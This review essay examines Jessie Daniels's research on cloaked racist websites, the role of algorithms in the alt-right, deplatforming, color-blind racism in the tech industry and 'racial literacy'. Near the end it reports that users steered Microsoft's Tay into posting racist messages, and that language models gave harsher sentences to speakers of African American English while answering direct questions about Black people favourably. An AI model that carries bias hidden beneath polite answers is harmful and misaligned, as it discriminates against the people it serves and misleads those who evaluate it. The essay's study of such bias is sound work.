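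Later research with a much larger sample supports Daniels's account of the skills students lack. In 2019 Breakstone and colleagues at Stanford tested 3,446 American high school students, who could use the internet while they worked. One task involved a climate change website with ties to the fossil fuel industry, a cloaked site in Daniels's sense. Of the students, 96 percent did not consider why those ties might make the site less credible. The problem evidently extends beyond race and persists among students who grew up online.

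Daniels thinks students need both technical skills, such as looking up who registered a domain, and enough knowledge of the history of racism to recognize a name like Duke's. Software filters catch only the most open hate speech, and the usual classroom advice to value many perspectives gives a student no reason to prefer the King Center to Stormfront. The educational psychologist Brendesha Tynes similarly told *HuffPost* that children should be taught to tell propaganda from legitimate sites. Daniels also suggests that young people of color may be better at spotting cloaked sites because they have experienced racism themselves. Her interviews could have tested this, but the chapter doesn't compare participants by race.

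### Algorithms and the alt-right

By 2018 Daniels no longer thought a white supremacist political breakthrough was remote. She wrote *The Algorithmic Rise of the “Alt-Right”* after the "Unite the Right" rally in Charlottesville, Virginia, in August 2017, where a white nationalist drove into a crowd of counterprotesters and killed one of them. She argues that in about 2008, social media platforms and their algorithms, the rules that decide what each user sees, began to change how white nationalists used the internet. In her account, algorithms deliver racist material to people who search for it and connect newcomers with like-minded racists. They also spread racist ideas faster and, with help from cable news, move them into mainstream debate.

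Her example of the first effect is Dylann Roof, who murdered nine Black worshippers at Emanuel AME Church in Charleston, South Carolina, in 2015. Roof had typed "black on white crime" into Google and found racist websites. He said this search changed him, and he might have started differently if the search engine had listed crime statistics first. But he chose a phrase that white nationalists use, so some of the racism was there before he saw the results. One case also can't establish how often such searches lead to violence. Millions of people have presumably seen bad search results on race without becoming violent.

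Pepe the Frog, her example of the second effect, fits less well. The message board 4chan, where white nationalists first linked the cartoon to Nazism, mostly puts the threads with the newest replies at the top and does not tailor what it shows to each user. The activists counted it as a victory when a journalist mentioned the connection on Twitter. Twitter's software may have helped spread the images, but Daniels can document only decisions by people, first the activists and then the reporters and politicians who reacted to them. Charlottesville raises a similar problem, because the organizers did much of their planning in private chat groups on Discord, where no ranking system chose what they saw.

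Daniels calls white nationalists "innovation opportunists" who seize on each new medium, and her example from before the internet is film. After *The Birth of a Nation* (1915) glorified the Klan, the Klan made its own feature films, such as *The Toll of Justice* (1923), and showed them in churches and schools. This supports her view that these groups look for opportunities in new technology. But the Klan of the 1920s was far bigger than Stormfront and grew without algorithms, which suggests that public sympathy mattered more than the medium.

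Chen, Nyhan and colleagues have since tested parts of this account in a 2023 *Science Advances* paper, using browsing data recorded in 2020 from more than a thousand Americans. A small group, already high in racial and gender resentment, did most of the viewing of extremist YouTube channels. They often subscribed to the channels or followed links from other sites, and YouTube rarely recommended such channels to anyone else. These findings fit what Daniels wrote about people who seek confirmation but conflict with what she wrote about newcomers. However, YouTube had changed its recommendations in 2019, so the study can't show what effect the earlier ones had while the alt-right was growing.

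The evidence on search looks similar. In a 2023 study in *Nature*, Robertson and colleagues compared the news sources that Google showed people with the ones they went on to read, and found that people chose more partisan sources than Google had offered. This is reassuring about ordinary news searches, but Roof's search was not ordinary, and a study of averages could easily miss a few phrases that return mostly propaganda.

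Experiments can provide better evidence of cause. Liu and colleagues (2025) built an imitation of YouTube and gave nearly 9,000 people either balanced or slanted recommendations. The slanted recommendations had little effect on their political opinions, at least in the short term. Gauthier and colleagues (2026) found a larger effect on X, formerly Twitter, after randomly assigning American users to a chronological or algorithmic feed for seven weeks in 2023. Users who switched to the algorithmic feed moved toward conservative positions on several issues and began following conservative activists, whom they kept following after they switched back.

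The X experiment is the best support so far for Daniels's claim that algorithms can shift mainstream opinion. But it concerns conservative politics, and a voter who becomes more conservative has not necessarily moved toward white nationalism. Her broader claim that search and social media algorithms "facilitated" the killings in Charleston and Charlottesville is plausible in the case of Roof's search but still unproven for Charlottesville.

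### Whether to remove them

After Charlottesville, several technology companies banned white nationalists from their services. Cloudflare, which protects websites from attack, dropped the neo-Nazi site The Daily Stormer, but its chief executive, Matthew Prince, said it was dangerous that he could decide on a whim who could be online. The EFF went further and argued that neither governments nor private companies should decide who gets to speak. The worry is reasonable because a few companies control services that almost every website needs, and they could later use the same power against people who aren't Nazis.

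Daniels replies that this way of thinking comes from Barlow, and that it suits an industry that profits from the free flow of information and prefers not to discuss race. She may be right about where the view comes from, but a principle with a convenient origin can still be sound. Her earlier work contains a better answer. Jouhari lost her home and her sense of safety because of a website, so leaving the site alone also did harm. Daniels points out that other democracies accept more limits on speech than the United States does. In 2002 a Norwegian court sent a man to prison for racist propaganda on a website, although the server was abroad.

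American law would not have forced the King site offline. The First Amendment protects most racist speech from the government, and federal law shields internet providers from liability for what their customers publish. Private companies may still refuse to host such speech. The King site's provider, SoftLayer, had rules about acceptable use, but told *HuffPost* that it hosted millions of domains and found enforcement difficult.

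A search engine can take the milder step of leaving a page online but ranking it lower. In 2011 Google said that its results were objective and that it omitted sites only when the law required it or someone was maliciously manipulating the rankings. By April 2017, with the King site still on the first page, the company admitted that it didn't "always get it right" and said it was changing its algorithms to favor more credible sources, according to Mic's *Googling 'Martin Luther King' returns neo-Nazi propaganda. Why won't Google fix it?*. Daniels was unimpressed, telling Mic, "There's no app for finding a moral compass." Her objection applies better to Roof, who was looking for racist material and might have found it on the second page, than to the seventeen-year-old in her study, who was looking for Martin Luther King and would have been well served by a search engine that put the King Center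 first.

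## Race in the technology industry and in AI

Google probably ranked the King site highly because so many pages linked to it, which didn't require anyone at the company to hold an opinion about race. Many engineers would argue from such cases that code is mathematics and so can't discriminate. They would say that a program applies one rule to everybody and can't treat a Black applicant worse than a white one if its designers leave race out of the data, whereas people get tired and have prejudices. Kleinberg and colleagues (2018), in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, compared bail decisions by New York City judges with an algorithm's choices. In their simulation, the algorithm could have jailed up to 42 percent fewer defendants with no increase in crime, and also reduced racial disparities.

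Other people in the industry accept that bias gets into software but expect good management to reduce it. They think a team with more Black and Latino engineers will catch problems that a mostly white and Asian team misses, and that training more graduates is the way to build such teams. Ethics principles give employees grounds for objecting to a product. Implicit-bias training shows people associations they didn't know they had without accusing anyone of bigotry, and a company can start it quickly.

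Daniels, who had worked in the industry at Talk City, thinks that the engineers are wrong about mathematics and that hiring, ethics programs and bias training are not enough.

### Color-blindness in the industry

In *Race and Racism in Internet Studies* (2013), Daniels reviewed about fifteen years of research on the structure of the internet, what people do there, and law and social control. She found that researchers had written a good deal about the identities of users who weren't white but had seldom asked how being white shaped the people who designed the technology or studied it. She also criticized their use of racial formation theory, Michael Omi and Howard Winant's account of how politics creates and changes racial categories.

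Ariadna Matamoros-Fernández and Johan Farkas used her review as the starting point for their systematic review of 104 articles on racism and social media. They found that researchers still made little use of critical race theory, so the field had not changed as much as Daniels wanted.

Daniels's 2015 article, *"My Brain Database Doesn't See Skin Color"*, is about color-blind racism in the technology industry and in theories of the web. The term, which the sociologist Eduardo Bonilla-Silva had popularized, means that people and institutions can uphold racial inequality while saying, often sincerely, that race doesn't matter. The remark in the title compares a mind to a database with no field for race, which nobody could use to find or correct a racial pattern.

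The charge of color-blind racism is hard to disprove when it rests on how people talk, because a manager who never mentions race and one who talks about "diversity" can both be accused of avoiding the subject. Evidence about outcomes is more useful. *Dissecting Racial Bias in an Algorithm Used to Manage the Health of Populations* (Obermeyer et al., 2019) examined software that picked patients for extra care. The software did not use race. It predicted each patient's future costs, and because the health system spent less on Black patients than on equally sick white ones, it rated Black patients as less needy. Correcting this would have raised the Black share of patients picked for extra help from 17.7 to 46.5 percent. The researchers could find the error only because they knew each patient's race. Their study shows that a program can discriminate without racial data, though a well-designed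 program may still do better than a biased judge.

### What racial literacy involves

Daniels worked out her alternative during her 2018–19 fellowship at Data & Society, where her co-authors, the policy analyst Mutale Nkonde and the computer scientist Darakhshan Mir, were also fellows. *Advancing Racial Literacy in Tech* (2019) proposed that everyone who designs or deploys technology should learn "racial literacy." It has three foundations: an intellectual understanding of how structural racism works in algorithms and platforms, the emotional skill to resolve racially stressful situations at work, and a commitment to reduce harm to communities of color.

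The idea goes back to her interviews with teenagers about cloaked websites. In a June 2019 talk, Data & Society's *Why Now is the Time for Racial Literacy in Tech*, she recalled that some teenagers who were skilled internet users still came away thinking slavery might not have been so bad. Those who saw through the sites combined technical skill with knowledge of history. The interviews are some evidence for the intellectual foundation but not for the emotional one.

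The intellectual part consists of six concepts from France Winddance Twine, a sociologist who studied white parents of Black children in Britain:

- Racism still exists and is not only a matter of history.
- Class, gender and sexuality affect how people experience race.
- People learn racial identities from social practices.
- They need a vocabulary for discussing race, racism and antiracism.
- They must interpret racial codes and practices accurately.
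- Whiteness has a symbolic value in society.

A parent could use all six. The fifth is the most useful to a programmer, because names, zip codes and dialects can stand in for race in a dataset.

The emotional part uses five stages from "The White Journey to Racial Awareness," a blog post by the education scholar Jal Mehta. Someone in "denial" sees no problem, and someone in "absence" would rather stay out of the discussion. In the "confessional" stage, people begin to understand racism and feel compelled to tell everyone about it. "Comfortable" people can recognize structural racism, and "transformational" people are committed to stopping the harm it does. Because the stages describe white people, they have little to offer a Black engineer who has been pointing out the problem for years.

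The commitment to action is the least developed foundation. It can come from staff or management. Once it exists, the paper recommends "proven management strategies" and cites John Kotter's eight steps for organizational change. These steps would suit almost any reform, and they give a team no guidance on when to delay or cancel a product.

The criticism of existing remedies is more persuasive. In an April 2019 Quartz essay, *"Color-blindness" is a bad approach to solving bias in algorithms*, Daniels disputed the "pipeline" argument that too few Black people graduate with the right degrees. Black people made up 6 percent of graduates in science and technology but 1 percent of technical workers at Google, Microsoft, Facebook and Twitter. For Hispanic people, the figures were 8 and 3 percent. A shortage of graduates can't explain the whole gap. But her conclusion that Black graduates "just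 don't get hired" goes further than the figures, which don't show how many applied or how many took a job and left.

People in the industry also told Daniels and her colleagues that companies say "background" or "experience" to avoid talking about race, and that the few Black and Latino employees end up educating everyone else. Daniels and her colleagues don't say how many people they spoke to.

Implicit-bias training relies on a computer test that measures how strongly people associate a group, such as Black people, with good or bad words. Daniels and her co-authors argue that the training has not worked after two decades, and they are probably right. Forscher and colleagues (2019) combined 492 studies and found that training and similar procedures could shift test scores a little, but these shifts did not lead to changes in behavior.

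The authors also blame the idea of implicit bias for suggesting that brains are "hard-wired" for prejudice. This is less fair, since many psychologists in the field think people learn these associations. One of the studies the authors cite to show that people can unlearn bias, by Rudman, Ashmore and Gary (2001), is a study of implicit bias. Students who took a seminar on prejudice finished it with less bias than other students. The result modestly supports the authors' proposal, since a whole seminar is closer to what they want than a short training session, but the students had chosen to take the seminar.

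### The arrest-record advertisements

The authors' main example began when a colleague searched online for Latanya Sweeney, a Black computer scientist at Harvard, and saw an ad asking whether she had been arrested. She never had. Sweeney (2013), in *Discrimination in Online Ad Delivery*, collected 2,184 full names of real people, using first names that parents had given mainly to Black babies or mainly to white ones. In the fall of 2012 she searched for each name on Google and on the Reuters website, which carried ads supplied by Google. The ads that raised the question of arrest came from Instant Checkmate, a company that sells public records. Her results show how many of its ads suggested an arrest record:

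| Website | Black-associated names | White-associated names |
|---|---|---|
| Reuters | 60% (291 of 488 ads) | 48% (308 of 638 ads) |
| Google | 92% (335 of 366 ads) | 80% (53 of 66 ads) |

Both differences are statistically significant, but on Google the bigger difference is in how often the company's ads appeared at all. An ad suggesting an arrest appeared for about 40 percent of the 835 Black-associated names Sweeney searched for and about 4 percent of the 1,349 white-associated names. The ads appeared whether or not the company had an arrest record for anyone with that name.

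Daniels and colleagues instead write that ads for Black-associated names suggested an arrest 81 to 86 percent of the time on Reuters and 92 to 95 percent on Google. In Sweeney's paper, those ranges describe names such as DeShawn, Darnell and Jermaine, the three with the highest rates among Black-associated names on Reuters. The ranges for names such as Geoffrey, Jill and Emma were 23 to 29 percent on Reuters and 0 to 60 percent on Google. Some names went against the pattern. Dustin, a mostly white name, drew arrest ads 81 percent of the time on Reuters and every time on Google, while Imani, a mostly Black name, usually drew neutral ads on Reuters. Daniels and colleagues exaggerate the difference in wording by quoting only the most extreme names, and they miss the much larger difference in how often the ads appeared on Google.

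They also conclude that there was "simply, a racial bias in the algorithm," but Sweeney left the cause open. An advertiser could give Google several versions of an ad, which Google's software showed equally at first before favoring whichever got the most clicks. If people clicked on "Arrested?" more often when the name sounded Black, the software would have reproduced their prejudice without anyone at either company intending it. Instant Checkmate might instead have supplied more arrest wording for Black-associated names, but the company told Sweeney that it gave Google the same text for groups of last names, regardless of first names.

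If users' clicks caused the skew in the ads, racial literacy could have helped. An engineer who understood that names are racial codes might have predicted that the software would pick up users' stereotypes, and asked for a test before launch. A colleague in denial would have answered that the code contained nothing about race, and the engineer would have needed some emotional skill to keep pressing the point. Literacy would only have led her to ask whether the ads were skewed, however, and finding out took thousands of searches and a statistical test. The remedy Sweeney proposed was also technical. Her software would score ads for racial skew and show the skewed ones less often. It would have to use information about race, which supports Daniels's argument against the color-blind view.

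The example also supports wider hiring more than the authors acknowledge. Someone found the problem by searching for a Black professor's name, and a company that employed more people with names like Latanya might have found it sooner.

### Whether the training works

Daniels and colleagues write that racial literacy "has already proven effective in the field of medicine," but the works they cite don't support this. *Promoting Racial Literacy in Schools* (2014), by Howard Stevenson, a psychologist whose methods they draw on, is about schools. An article by Felder, Stevenson and Gasman is about race in doctoral training. The work closest to medicine is Schroeder and DiAngelo's, on a project about whiteness at the University of Washington's nursing school, but changing a school's climate doesn't prove that its graduates treat patients better.

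No published study seems to have tested whether engineers with this training build fairer products. Research on other diversity training gives reason for caution. Chang and colleagues (2019), in *The Mixed Effects of Online Diversity Training*, randomly assigned about 3,000 employees of a global company to a short course, mainly on attitudes toward women, or to a placebo course. The training improved attitudes among the groups that had been less supportive of women but did not change their behavior. A longer course on race might do better, but to find out, its designers would have to measure participants' later behavior as well as their opinions of the course.

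The authors promised online videos, an assessment tool, a curriculum for computer science classes, further research, pilot workshops and a meeting in late 2019. The project does not seem to have published the curriculum or the tool. The Civic Tech Field Guide, a directory of technology projects, still listed it as active in 2023, but the entry, *racial literacy in tech* (2021), may have been out of date.

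The idea has had more influence in schools. New York City's program for teaching computer science in public schools adopted the three foundations, according to CS4All's *Racial Literacy in Tech*, and helps teachers use Stevenson's model for handling racially stressful encounters. Other educators have turned the model into a checklist that computer science teachers can use to review their own classes. The proposal has therefore reached some people who may train future engineers, but there is little sign that it changed the companies it addressed.

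### The "high-tech Jim Crow" warning

In her Data & Society talk, Daniels warned that unless people in technology deliberately dealt with race, they would certainly end up "recreating a high-tech Jim Crow," a reference to the laws that segregated the American South until the 1960s. She meant that algorithms, AI and machine learning would automate segregation and inequality and spread them faster. But she also said it would be naive to think racial literacy could dismantle structures of inequality, and claimed only that it could help people do less harm. That aim is more modest and believable than the "different world" she and her co-authors had described.

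She also told the audience how she had become racially literate. Some 25 years earlier, she had assumed that people who complained of racism were too sensitive. Then she had to transcribe more than 250 interviews with middle-class Black Americans, and she found the evidence undeniable. She wondered how to reproduce such moments on a larger scale.

Daniels complained in the same talk that discussions of ethics and fairness in technology had hidden race behind abstractions. That is true of many corporate principles, but the best-known dispute in the field was explicitly about race. In 2016 ProPublica reported that, among defendants who were not rearrested, a risk score used in American courts had labeled Black people high-risk nearly twice as often as white people. Mathematicians then proved that when two groups have different rearrest rates, an imperfect score can't indicate the same likelihood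 of rearrest in both groups and also make each kind of error equally often in both. Racial literacy might help people see what is at stake in choosing between these kinds of fairness, but it doesn't determine which they should choose.

In her Quartz essay, Daniels makes the more practical suggestion that design teams ask how racial bias might influence their product, which existing racial structures might affect the design, and how the team's own racial makeup shapes its thinking. Her example is SketchFactor, an app that let users report "sketchy" parts of town so that others could avoid them. Anyone who asked the first question would have realized that users might mark Black neighborhoods as dangerous. Asking these questions takes a few minutes and needs no training course, so this part of her proposal is worth adopting even without evidence that the rest works.

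Some of her other examples are now several years old. Microsoft's chatbot Tay began posting racist messages within a day of its launch in 2016, after users set out to corrupt it. The complaint that face recognition works only on white faces drew on *Gender Shades*, a 2018 study by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru. They tested software that guessed a person's sex and found error rates of up to 34.7 percent for darker-skinned women but no more than 0.8 percent for lighter-skinned men.

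The best face-matching systems are now far more accurate for every group, but some systems in use still had large gaps between groups. In December 2025 the British government published tests of software that police used to search for suspects. At one low setting, the software returned false matches in 0.04 percent of searches for white people, 4.0 percent for Asian people and 5.5 percent for Black people. The government said it had bought a replacement that showed no significant bias in testing.

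Daniels gave her warning before chatbots came into wide use. She does not appear to have published much about AI since 2022, and she has no known public position on AI alignment or catastrophic risk. Later research on language models bears on her idea of color-blind racism. Hofmann and colleagues (2024) gave models statements in African American English or standard English and asked them to sentence the speakers in imaginary murder trials. The models sentenced 27.7 percent of the African American English speakers to death, compared with 22.8 percent of the standard English speakers. But when the researchers asked about Black people directly, the newer models gave mostly complimentary answers.

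Those models date from 2023 or earlier, so the study can't show how current ones behave. Their developers had tried to train racism out of them, but had mostly made them express it less openly. In that case, the conscious effort to address race that Daniels asks for was not enough.
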